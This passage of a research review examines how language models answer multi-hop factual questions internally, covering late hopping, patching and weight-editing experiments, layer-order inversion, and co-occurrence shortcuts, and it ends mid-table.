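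A control experiment could measure that share by inserting a random vector of the same length, or a hidden state from an unrelated question, in all the same places and counting how many failures this repairs. Biran and colleagues report no such control in the main text or the appendices. They report that back-patching kept the correct answers at 100%, but they applied the same rule, so an answer counted as correct if just one of the 496 pairs left it unharmed. Copying a state down by a single layer will often change very little, so many answers could pass this test easily.

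*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) includes a control of the kind missing here, though for math problems instead of two-hop questions. It took about 65,000 successful patches in Llama 3.1 8B and replaced each transferred state with a random vector of equal length. The success rate fell to 20.7%, so most of the effect came from what the hidden states contained. But 20.7% is still high under a rule that needs only one success. If a question had ten successful pairs and each independently had a 20.7% chance of still working, at least one would work about 90% of the time. The test also included only patches that had already succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often a random vector would repair a failure without that selection.

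The layers in which back-patching worked were more informative than the totals. In LLaMA 2 13B, repairs at "is" came mostly from patching upper source layers into lower target layers, as late hopping predicts. Repairs at "Imagine" more often used lower source layers, where the model resolves the first hop. Biran and colleagues think these repairs helped the model finish identifying Lennon. That is plausible, but it would mean the repairs completed the first hop, so they don't show that the layers above it lacked the second fact.

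Liu and colleagues interpret the same result differently. They propose that a model recalls many related entities with varying strength and then picks one, without having to complete the hops in order. Copying a late state into a lower layer would then strengthen the recall of entities near the answer, making the right choice more likely. They also argue that a layer-by-layer account does not easily explain why written steps help. This second argument is weaker, because late hopping predicts that benefit too, since writing "John Lennon" returns the bridge to the first layer. But back-patching alone cannot show whether a second lookup finally has the right input or a half-recalled answer gets a general boost.

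Back-patching works only with some layer pairs for a given question, and Biran and colleagues identified those pairs by checking against the known answer. They do not present it as a practical way to get better answers, and recommend chain of thought for that instead.

### Putting the bridge in by hand

If the bridge is missing or late, supplying it at a middle layer should help. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, had tried this a year earlier on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, which have 12 and 36 layers. One of their prompts asks where the world's largest coral reef lies without naming the reef, so the memory to inject is "The Great Barrier Reef". The method uses the unembedding matrix in reverse to convert the name's tokens into a vector, multiplies the vector by a chosen strength, and adds it to the output of one attention sublayer. In one example, the probability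 of "Australia" rose by 189%.

The researchers tested every layer at strengths from 1 to 15 and reported the best combination for each model and dataset. On 106 handwritten pairs of prompts, the probability of the right next token rose by an average of 45% in GPT-2 Small and 68% in GPT-2 Large. On 1,000 automatically generated pairs, it rose by 424% and 204% respectively. These relative increases start from a very low base. GPT-2 Small gave the right token an average probability of under 0.1% on the generated two-hop prompts, so even a fivefold increase would leave it below 1%. The probability was no higher when the prompt named the bridge. The 424% figure is therefore poor evidence about combining facts, because it comes from questions where the model could barely produce the second fact on its own.

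The handwritten prompts are a better test. In GPT-2 Small, the probability was 8.7% for two-hop prompts and 15.7% for the corresponding one-hop prompts, so leaving out the bridge seemed to lower it. Injecting random common words instead of the bridge lowered the probability by about 4% to 10% in both models. This control shows that the content of the injection matters, but not that the bridge would otherwise have come late, because injecting the bridge would also help if it never appeared at all. "The Great Barrier Reef" may also raise the probability of "Australia" just because the two names often occur together.

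Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, looked more closely at the failures themselves. They sorted errors that LLaMA 2 7B made on a sample of 200 two-hop questions:

| Type of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops at the bridge | "France" for the head of state of a person's country | 36% |
| The bridge does not clearly emerge | "United Kingdom" or "Italy" for the nationality of an American singer | 15% |
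| The bridge emerges too late | "Los Angeles" for the capital of the country where a song originated | 14% |
| The model uses a shortcut | "Italy" for the home country of the sport of an Italian-born footballer | 12% |

Late hopping is one of several causes here, and not the most common. Even the 14% is uncertain, because Li and colleagues defined the category by the kind of wrong answer, one that is close to the right answer and fits the bridge. They showed the late bridge with a logit-lens reading for one example and did not report a measured delay for every error in the group. Stopping at the bridge could also result from lateness, if the model identifies France with too few layers left to find its president.

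The same study gives better evidence that models use the bridge at all. The researchers removed the bridge from the hidden state at the last position by lowering its logit-lens scores to the lowest score of any token. Doing this in layers 15 to 20 reduced the probability of the right answer, while removing randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

They then built a repair method called CREME, which makes a small permanent change to the model's weights. One of their questions asked for the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. The model answered "France", but Dupin's creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. Li and colleagues ran the model on this question and on the second-hop question, which names Poe. They then edited the output weights of one attention sublayer, around layers 18 and 19, so that the sublayer's input from the first run produced its output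 from the second.

After the edit, the model answered "United States of America" to new phrasings of the question. It also changed its answer about the city where Dupin's creator died from "Paris" to "Baltimore, Maryland". The edit had not involved any question about a place of death, so this second change suggests that the edit supplied Poe himself and not only his nationality. Across the LLaMA 2 test questions, though, the benefit carried over only partly. The average relative gain in the right answer's probability was about 1,700% on the question used for the edit but 127% on other questions with the same first hop.

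The researchers also checked how often the right answer became more probable than the model's earlier wrong one. In LLaMA 2 7B, CREME raised this rate from 59.5% to 87.5% on the edited questions and from 35.7% to 52.9% on paraphrases, while memory injection reached only 63.0% and 40.3%. The starting figure of 59.5% is strangely high for questions the model got wrong, perhaps because the score averages over all the tokens in a name instead of being based on the text the model would write.

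Both methods require knowing the bridge entity beforehand. Sakarvadia and colleagues inject its name, and CREME needs a second-hop question that contains it. In LLaMA 2 7B, CREME worked with 12 or 13 layers still to run, so those layers must be able to complete many second hops when given the right input.

### Back attention and the competing answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, accept part of the late-hopping explanation but add a competing one. They studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where "Mozart" comes before "mother". The position of "Mozart" cannot receive information from a later word, so the model cannot complete the first hop until it reaches "mother". In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", by contrast, both relations come before the song title. Word order can therefore affect how soon a model can find the bridge.

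The researchers compared three possible answers in LLaMA 2 7B for each of 568 chains of three people. For example, if the chain leads to the spouse of Mozart's mother, the correct answer is Leopold. Mozart's mother, Maria, is the bridge, and skipping the first relation leads to Mozart's own spouse, Constanze. The correct person ranked first in 52.3% of the chains, the bridge in 42.4%, and the person reached by skipping the first relation in 5.3%.

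Yu and colleagues traced these errors by adding up how much individual neurons contribute to an answer's score. In one-hop questions, layers 7 to 20 mostly expanded a name into facts about the person, and layers 20 to 31 selected the fact that matched the relation in the question. In the failed two-hop questions, the last position drew heavily on "mother" at about layer 28, after the layers that could have expanded "Maria" into facts about Maria had already run. The few remaining layers raised the score of her spouse, Leopold, but they raised Maria's score more, because the upper layers at "mother" were already set to output her name as the next word.

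This account explains why the model stops at the bridge entity in a large share of errors, and why the right answer can be decodable even when the model fails. A simple lack of knowledge explains neither. On this account, "too late" means that the upper layers still have some access to the second fact, but not enough to outweigh the bridge entity.

Back attention, Yu and colleagues' proposed remedy, is a trainable version of back-patching. After an ordinary pass, a lower layer attends to the hidden states that higher layers produced at all positions. It learns which of them to use and adds the result to its own input, and then the rest of the pass runs again. In one example, back attention learned to bring information from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last position.

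With this component at layer 6, accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. Two other Llama models improved by similar amounts. But the original models received no training on the task, and the comparison does not include a model trained on the same questions without back attention. Some of the gain may come from learning the format or the kinds of answer in the dataset.

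In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained three small transformers from scratch on the same data, sums of two and three numbers, so their results can be compared directly. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%. Back attention, which returns information to a lower layer, therefore raised accuracy about as much as adding a layer. Since the task was addition, the result may not carry over to factual recall.

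The methods differ in what someone has to know before using them:

| Method | What changes | Is the bridge needed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-patching | A late hidden state replaces an earlier one | No, but finding a working layer pair took the answer |
| Memory injection | The bridge's name enters one attention output | Yes |
| CREME | One attention sublayer gets new weights | Yes, for the question used in the edit |
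| Back attention | A trained component feeds higher layers back to a lower one | No, but the training needs questions with answers |

### Moving the facts to other layers

All four methods change when or how strongly the bridge is available. Researchers can also test late hopping by choosing which layer holds a fact, without changing the question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. It uses ROME, a technique that writes a new fact into the weights of a single MLP sublayer.

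For example, researchers could teach the model that the tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower. The correct answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" would then be France, with the new fact supplying the first hop. If they instead taught it that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain, the new fact would supply the second hop. Late hopping predicts that teaching a first-hop fact should work best in a low layer and teaching a second-hop fact should work best in a high one.

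| Edited layer | New first-hop fact: recalled alone | Used in two-hop question | New second-hop fact: recalled alone | Used in two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

Both predictions held, although the single-fact columns complicate the first. Edits in higher layers were much less reliable when the wording of the question changed, and this alone would make a first-hop fact less useful at layer 20. Dividing the two-hop figure by the single-fact figure roughly corrects for this, and the result still drops from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20.

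The model also recalled second-hop facts far less reliably from layer 20 than from layer 5, but it used the layer 20 facts more often in two-hop questions. The weaker recall makes this result more persuasive. With the same rough correction, the rate rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20. The numbers are small, about 14 correct answers out of 359 at layer 5 and 36 at layer 20. Still, this is the most direct support for late hopping among these experiments, because the researchers chose which layer held the fact instead of inferring its location from a hidden state.

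Copying each fact into six layers raised the average two-hop accuracy to 31.6%, compared with 16.1% for a single edit at layer 5. The copies make a fact more likely to be available both before and after the bridge appears, but they also damaged the model. On a separate test, the share of neighboring facts it preserved fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

He and colleagues also found the competition that Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou described. After a first-hop edit at layer 5, the bridge displaced about 30% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. In the unedited GPT-J the figure was 3%, which is hard to reconcile with the frequent bridge answers in LLaMA 2. The two groups used different questions and prompts, and He and colleagues gave the model examples that encouraged it to answer directly.

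*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) agrees that late or mismatched bridges break two-hop answers, but it attributes the lateness to fine-tuning, the further training that researchers use to teach a model new facts. If that is right, some of the late hopping in edited and fine-tuned models comes from how researchers added the facts, and late hopping may be less common for facts learned in pretraining.

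## Whether the bridge is found before the answer

Late hopping assumes that a model finds the bridge before the answer. Biran and colleagues inferred this order from the average layers at which each appeared in two-hop questions, and it has since become a common view of latent reasoning in general. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) review the research and conclude that transformers seem to run an internal chain of thought across their layers. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned to find paths through a tree, using certain attention heads to climb one level per layer.

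Liu and colleagues put the claim in a strict form so that they could test it. Each hop has its own group of layers, F, which takes an entity and a relation and produces the next entity:

e2 = F₁(e1, r1), e3 = F₂(e2, r2), and so on for longer chains

Because computation only moves upward, F₁ has to sit below F₂. No entity should therefore appear before the one it depends on.

The model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an eight-layer transformer trained only on invented entities and relations, does find the bridge before the answer. Besides reading its hidden states, the researchers replaced the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 with one from a different fact about the same entity. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, while random noise in the same place lowered its accuracy. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with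 a different answer, so the right answer could not already have been stored there. The second hop therefore depended on the first. A model trained on internet text, however, has other ways to reach an answer, such as learning that two names tend to occur together. This model never saw ordinary text, and the researchers tested it on combinations of facts that were not in its training data.

### Layer-order inversion

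Liu and colleagues tested whether models find the bridges before the answer on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with up to four hops that gives several phrasings and the intermediate facts for each question. A four-hop version of the running example would be "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The chain goes from "Imagine" through three bridges, John Lennon, Yoko Ono and Japan, to the answer, Tokyo.

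The tests covered two models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and used Patchscopes to look for each entity. The table shows how many questions each model got right, and how many it got wrong despite knowing each individual fact. For the questions it got right, the last two columns give the average lowest layer at which the first bridge (Lennon) could be decoded at the head entity, and the answer (Tokyo) at the last token.

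| Model | Hops | Right | Wrong, all facts known | First bridge decodable | Answer decodable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 298 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 366 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 178 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions appeared 1.4 layers before the first bridge, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. It is as if "Tokyo" appeared before the name of the song's performer.

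On these averages, only one of the six rows shows an inversion. Liu and colleagues count more cases because they also compare the answer with later bridges. In three-hop questions on Llama 3, for example, the answer appeared at layer 4.64 and the second bridge at layer 7.41. That also violates the strict order, since the answer depends on both bridges.

Counts of individual questions are stronger evidence. For Llama 3, the researchers checked which came first, the first bridge or the answer, in the questions where they could decode both.

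| Hops | Questions | Answer strictly first | Answer first or in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 43% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 59% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 80% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the share of strict inversions are 31% to 43% for two hops and 61% to 77% for four, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The answer came before the bridge in more than a third of the two-hop questions, so Liu and colleagues' statement that two-hop questions show no inversion is true only of the averages. The answer can come later on average even when it often comes first, because an answer that comes after the bridge may come much later. For example, if the bridge always appears at layer 5 and the answer appears at layers 3, 3 and 24 in three questions, the answer's average is layer 10, although it comes first in two of the three. Biran and colleagues' averages have the same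 weakness.

### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues propose a different account, which they call *probabilistic recall and extraction*. In the lower layers, the MLP sublayers recall many entities related to the question, to varying degrees. Some recall builds up through the layers at one position, as in the ordered account. At "Imagine", the model recalls Lennon and then perhaps Ono. Recall also happens at later positions, where the words so far may be enough to suggest an answer. By the end of a question about a capital, a spouse and a famous song, "Tokyo" may already be somewhat active, even if no layer has identified Lennon. Attention in the deeper layers then selects the entity that fits the question.

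They express this as a sum over routes. For a question with k hops, the probability of the right answer is roughly

P(ordered) × P(hop 1) × … × P(hop k) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + a remainder for all other routes

P(ordered) and P(direct) are the probabilities that the model takes the ordered and direct routes. In this account, the ordered hops are only one of several possible routes.

Activation patching experiments tested whether early recall matters by damaging one part of a clean run at a time. In GPT-J, damaging the lower layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than damaging them at the head entity did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, damage at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than damage at the head entity. Damaging the attention output in deep layers at the last token had a clear effect, which also grew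 with the number of hops.

Neither GPT-J nor Llama 3 clearly shows an early answer that the model then relies on. Early recall at the last tokens mattered most in GPT-J, but there the answer appeared after the first bridge on average at every length. In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions appeared before the first bridge, but early recall mattered much less.

An effect at the last token shows that information derived from "Imagine" had reached that token in a low layer, but it doesn't show whether the information was Tokyo, Lennon or just the song.

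### Noisy readings and unfiltered shortcuts

An average of layer 4.24 is suspicious because Patchscopes produces accidental matches in the lowest layers. Suppose the answer can be decoded only from layer 20 upward, but in each lower layer there is a one-in-five chance that at least one generated text mentions it by accident. The average earliest layer would then be 4.9. With 96 texts per layer, a one-in-five chance requires only about one text in 430 to mention the answer.

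Such noise could produce an inversion if the later entities in a chain are more often well-known places and the earlier ones more often people. At the last token of four-hop questions, Llama 3's three bridges first appeared at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1 on average, and the answer at layer 4.2. This decline would be expected if the model recalls later entities early, but also if names become more common along the chain. Searching for "Tokyo" in hidden states from unrelated questions would be a useful control, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing this.

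The strictest filter across the whole dataset discarded 90% of the texts. It shrank the difference in four-hop questions on Llama 3 from 1.4 layers to 0.2, with the first bridge at layer 5.93 and the answer at 5.76. Discarding 90% for each question separately left a difference of 0.8 layers. The answer still came before the first bridge under both filters, but a difference of 0.2 layers is very small. Filtering may also keep some accidental matches, since a text about a capital city resembles a question that asks for one.

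The early answers could also be real but come from shortcuts. The correct subset excludes questions for which the model lacked one of the single facts, which removes the most obvious cases. But unlike Biran and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not delete parts of each question to see whether the model could still answer it. A question would stay in the subset if the model knew all four facts but still got "Tokyo" from "capital" and "Imagine".

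Their equation suggests that such cases should become more common as questions get longer. Suppose a model takes the ordered route 70% of the time, with each hop succeeding 80% of the time. It takes the direct route the other 30% of the time and gets the right answer in half of those cases. With two hops, the ordered route contributes 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.45 and the direct route 0.15, so a quarter of the right answers are direct. With four hops, the ordered route contributes 0.29, and the direct share rises to about a third. A sample of correct answers therefore contains a larger share of shortcuts when chains are longer, so inversion would increase even if every ordered answer kept a strict order.

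The subset sizes hint that Llama 3 may have answered more of the four-hop questions by association than of the three-hop ones. Among the questions for which it knew all the facts, it answered 59% correctly with two hops, 41% with three and 41% with four. If it could only work through the hops in order, and each extra hop added another chance to fail, the rate should have fallen again between three and four hops. GPT-J's rate did keep falling, from 44% to 27% to 19%. But Llama 3's four-hop questions may instead have involved better-known facts.

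A bridge can also leave no separate trace even when the model takes no shortcut. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines CODI, a model that produces extra hidden states instead of written steps before it answers. On a three-hop calculation, both intermediate results appeared in these states. On longer chains of up to 31 hops, only the last intermediate result appeared, and the final input reached the answer by a direct path. Arithmetic steps may be easier to merge than facts about people, so it is uncertain whether factual questions work the same way.

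### Do longer questions use higher layers?

If hops ran one after another, a four-hop question should need more layers than a two-hop question. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this without decoding any entity. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later computation changed. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's effect, to get a depth score that is higher when a model depends more on its upper layers. On MQuAKE, the score did not increase with the number of hops.

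This is independent evidence against a strict sequence, since it does not share the weaknesses of Patchscopes. But it comes from 20 questions for each number of hops, and the depth score counts only a layer's effect on *later* token positions. If the model looks up the second fact at the last token, just before it begins the answer, the score would leave out much of that computation.

Csordás and colleagues also found that layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B depended little on one another's results and mostly refined the next-token prediction. This fits late hopping fairly well, though it contradicts the idea that the model works through the hops in order across all its layers. If the upper half rarely builds on earlier results, a bridge that first emerges there will come too late to be useful.

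### Compositional and direct processing

The average position of a bridge means little if some questions don't involve a bridge at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick investigated whether this happens, using 18 kinds of two-step task. Each prompt contained ten examples, such as a film title followed by its director's birth year, and then a new title. It did not name the director or the relations, because naming the relations might have encouraged the model to work in steps.

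For tasks where Llama 3 3B had at least ten fully correct cases, the researchers used the logit lens to find the highest rank that an intermediate result reached in any layer. They scored each case by the reciprocal of that rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. In 82% of cases, the score was either at least 0.5 or below 0.1. The researchers call the high-scoring cases *compositional* and the low-scoring cases *direct*.

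Researchers also tested whether the intermediate results affected the model's answers. For instance, they took a hidden state from a run in which the model was translating one word's opposite into German, and inserted it into a run translating another word's opposite into Spanish. The model became more likely to give the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite. This would be hard to explain if the state contained only the German answer, so it probably contained the opposite itself. But the German answer also became more likely, so the state contained more than this bridge. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies' headquarters and chief executives, but they were larger in the compositional cases than in the direct ones.

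The kind of processing the model used was related to how it represented the words. In some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to every input's representation led to the representation of the right answer, without the bridge. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the signs of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65). The relationship held in four other models, but it was weaker when the researchers used a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens (r² = 0.30), and it rests on only 12 tasks.

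If this division is right, whether a model finds the bridge before the answer depends on the task. The bridge may come first in one task and never appear in another, so an average over both would not describe either one. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at each task separately, they also found clear intermediate results in many of the cases that models answered wrongly, so a model can find the bridge and still fail.

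### Several candidates at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) propose in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* that a model may also represent several bridges in parallel. When they asked LLaMA 2 13B for the first letter of the color of a common banana, they expected "yellow" to be active in the middle layers, along with weaker alternatives such as "brown" and "green", and the letters "y", "b" and "g" to follow with corresponding strengths. In the running example, a model might represent Lennon strongly and Paul McCartney weakly, and then Yoko Ono strongly and Linda McCartney weakly.

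For the main test, they gave four models 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as what the calling code is for the country where someone was born. They recorded the logit-lens scores of 117 countries in each layer and fitted a linear formula that used these scores to predict the last-layer scores of all the possible answers. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. In the middle layers, the country scores predicted the final answers better on average than the answers' own scores did.

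The formula worked less well on questions about 100 invented people, which had no right answer, but it still explained more than 30% of the variation. The model seems to turn a vague guess about a country into a matching guess about its calling code.

Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation. An Italian-sounding name might activate both "Italy" and Italy's calling code separately, which would produce the same correlation. If the candidate bridges and answers do depend on each other, the model processes many candidates in parallel but still in order, since the candidate bridges became active first and then faded as the candidate answers became more active. The logit lens could have missed answers in the lowest layers, where Liu and colleagues found theirs, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other about early recall.

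The studies differ more clearly about how the answer replaces the bridge. Liu and colleagues attribute the final selection mainly to attention, while Shalev and colleagues found that feed-forward (MLP) sublayers were mainly responsible for replacing candidate bridges with candidate answers. Biran and colleagues' measurements also point to the MLP sublayers, so the selection half of the recall-and-extract account needs better evidence.

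### What late hopping can still explain

Late hopping applies only when a model depends on the bridge, so it is compatible with direct answers and early guesses. The best evidence for this claim does not depend on decoding. When He, Chen and colleagues wrote new facts into GPT-J, second-hop facts worked better in two-hop questions if they were placed in higher layers. GPT-J is one of the two models in which Liu and colleagues dispute that the bridge generally comes before the answer.

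Late hopping should therefore matter most for questions that offer no useful association, because the model can answer them only by finding the bridge. It explains less about famous pairs, for which the model may have the answer early, and about failures in which the bridge appears in time but the model gives another answer. If several candidates are active at once, lateness is also a matter of degree, since Lennon may be weakly present at layer 6 but not strong enough to bring up "Yoko Ono" until layer 20.

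Researchers could test this by removing every MQuAKE question that a model can answer with part of the text deleted, then measuring the order again. If the inversion disappears, shortcuts caused it, and the ordered account would still hold for questions that really require several hops. If the inversion remains, and searches in unrelated questions rule out accidental matches, then the layer at which a bridge becomes decodable is an unreliable sign of whether the model found it too late.

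## How shortcuts arise and what they look like inside the model

A shortcut can bring an answer into a model's hidden states before the bridge entity appears, or without the bridge appearing at all. Models learn shortcuts because training adjusts the weights to give each next word in the training text a higher probability, without requiring a particular route to that word. If the word is "Yoko", a route through John Lennon and a direct association with "Imagine" both reduce the error.

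### Two kinds of shortcut

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut, named after the parts of a subject-relation-object triplet. In a subject-object shortcut, the model goes straight from the head entity to an answer that often appears with it in training text, such as from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono", whatever the question asks about that entity. Part of a name can be enough, since a model that has learned nothing about the University of Washington can still connect it with the United States through the word "Washington". In a relation-object shortcut, the model goes from the wording of the relation to an answer that often appears with that wording, whatever the entity, as when it completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono".

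One of their examples allows both kinds of shortcut. It is an unfinished sentence that ends with "the country of", and the correct completion is the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The two-hop route goes from Johansson to 1984, and from 1984 to the United States, where Los Angeles held the Games. But Johansson was also born in the United States, so her name and the country's name often appear together. The phrase "the country of" also favors the United States, because the United States is such a common answer and has hosted more Summer Olympics than any other country. A correct answer is therefore almost no evidence of which route the model took.

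Changing the person separates the routes:

| Person | Born | Two hops | Subject-object shortcut | Relation-object shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlett Johansson | United States, 1984 | United States | United States | United States |
| Emma Stone | United States, 1988 | South Korea | United States | United States |
| Prince Harry | United Kingdom, 1984 | United States | United Kingdom | United States |
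| Adele | United Kingdom, 1988 | South Korea | United Kingdom | United States |

The routes lead to different answers only for Adele. Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude coincidences like Johansson's birthplace from SOCRATES, their test set for two-hop answers without shortcuts.

In 2019, Min and colleagues found the same problem in reading comprehension. Systems could often answer questions meant to require two passages by using only one.

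### Co-occurrence and single facts

The early evidence that co-occurrence drives factual answers comes from studies of single facts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) covers 32 BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. It examines whether a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" uses the word "born" or just picks a place that often appears with Obama.

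The direct experiment would be to change how often the names appear together and train the model again, which was too expensive. They estimated the effect by comparing existing cases instead. For example, "Safari" appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences of the training text and with "Google" in 256. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "Safari is a product of", for which Apple is right, and altered prompts such as "Safari was sold to", for which it is not. They then compared how often a model chose the subject's most frequent companion (Apple) with how often it chose the next most frequent (Google):

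effect = Σ P(c) × [P(chosen | most frequent, c) − P(chosen | next most frequent, c)]

Here c is one of five ranges for the number of shared sentences, from at most one to over 1,000. Comparing within a range keeps the raw number of shared sentences from distorting the result. The researchers made similar estimates for relation-object shortcuts and for exact match, in which a model repeats a sentence it saw in training. The effects are in percentage points:

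| Model | Subject-object | Relation-object | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BERT-large | 19.8 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| 25 retrained BERT models, average | 17.8 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.8 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

In models with random weights, the subject-object effect was within half a point of zero, so the effect comes from training. The dominant kind of shortcut varies by model, as the RoBERTa results show.

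The subject-object effect varied widely between relations. It was about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers, but 1.9 for places of birth, the relation in the Obama example, and practically zero for occupations. Some of the large effects may have a narrower cause. For continents, where the effect was 51 points, the altered prompts included "X is not located in" and "X is mistakenly believed to be in". A model that overlooks the negation will keep giving the usual continent. It has then failed to use the whole prompt, but it doesn't necessarily ignore relations in general. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the word counts and the predictions, which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they cannot test.

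Kang and Choi (2023) studied the same problem in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*. According to Yang, Kassner and colleagues, the paper found that a model can prefer a frequently co-occurring word to the correct one. For instance, a model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada.

The shortcut is easier to see in these single-fact cases, where it can produce a wrong answer. In a two-hop question it usually produces the right answer, because the head entity and the answer tend to appear together precisely when the chain between them is true.

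### How often the two ends of a chain appear together

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, measured opportunities for shortcuts by counting how often a question's head entity and final answer appeared together in Wikipedia. They used 3,000 questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, and in more than two-thirds of them the pair appeared together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, so a model hardly needs to identify Twitter's chief executive to give that person's citizenship. "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never appeared together, although Trump was the right answer to a question about the head of state of Rivers's country. Counts from Dolma, a public collection of training text, were similar, with a correlation of 0.74.

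Some of the counts look too high. Wikipedia supposedly mentions "Fanta" together with "Atlanta", where the drink's manufacturer has its headquarters, 25,834 times. Perhaps the search also matched words such as "fantasy" and "fantastic". Even an accurate count shows only that a model could have learned the shortcut.

To find out whether models use such associations, Ju and colleagues looked for "knowledge neurons", individual units in the MLP sublayers that contribute strongly to an answer. For each neuron, they raised its value from zero to its normal level w̄ in m = 20 steps and added up how sensitive the answer's probability P was at each step:

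attribution = (w̄ / m) × Σ ∂P(k w̄ / m) / ∂w, for k = 1 to m

The sum approximates how much the neuron raises the answer's probability when everything else stays the same. If that probability is normally 0.60 but 0.35 with the neuron set to zero, the attribution is about 0.25. Neurons with an attribution above 0.2 counted as crucial.

If a model answers a multi-hop question by recalling each fact in turn, it should reuse many of the neurons it needs for the one-hop questions. The researchers measured this overlap as the share of crucial one-hop neurons that were also crucial for the multi-hop question. In GPT-J, the overlap was 3.4% when the two ends of the chain appeared together at most ten times, and 2.9% when they appeared together more often. When the model wrote out its steps, the figures were 3.6% and 3.5%.

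Consistent with the hypothesis, frequent pairs had lower overlap at all three attribution thresholds the researchers tried, with and without written steps. But the differences are tiny, and overlap is so low in every condition that it can't separate questions answered by shortcut from the rest. Ju and colleagues suggest that many of the crucial neurons respond to a question's wording instead of its facts, which would make the measure very noisy.

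### Why an edited fact does not reach the two-hop answer

Shortcuts become a practical problem when someone edits a fact. Ju and colleagues give the example of asking which continent will host the next Olympic Games. Suppose a model has learned that the host country is Japan and answers "Asia". Someone then edits the host country to France. If the model makes two hops, it now goes from the Games to France and from France to Europe. If it has a direct association between the Games and Asia, it will name France as the host country but still answer "Asia" when asked for the continent, because the edit changed the weights that supply the country but not the association.

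The researchers edited the facts in the 3,000 MQuAKE chains with three methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and asked each combined question in three phrasings. They counted a shortcut failure when the model answered every one-hop question correctly after the edit but still gave the old answer to the combined question. Depending on the model and method, this happened with at least one phrasing in 15% to 24% of chains, and with all three in 9% to 12%. The ends of chains that failed in all three phrasings appeared together more often on average.

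But an old answer does not prove that the model took a shortcut, because the model may have made both hops and found the old version of a fact on the way. In He, Chen and colleagues' experiments with ROME, GPT-J could recall new second-hop facts from a low layer but rarely used them in two-hop questions, which makes this a serious possibility. If the second hop runs in higher layers, where the old fact is still in place, it will lead to the old answer without any direct association. The 15% to 24% therefore probably includes some late second hops as well as shortcuts. The link with co-occurrence suggests that real shortcuts contribute, though old facts about famous entities may also be harder to overwrite.

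Ju and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. For chains whose ends appeared together more than ten times, they found the neurons that were crucial for the combined question in all three phrasings and set them to zero. The table gives the percentage of chains with at least one old answer and the percentage with at least one correct new answer, before and after erasing these neurons.

| Model and editing method | Old answer, before → after | Correct new answer, before → after |
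|---|---|---|
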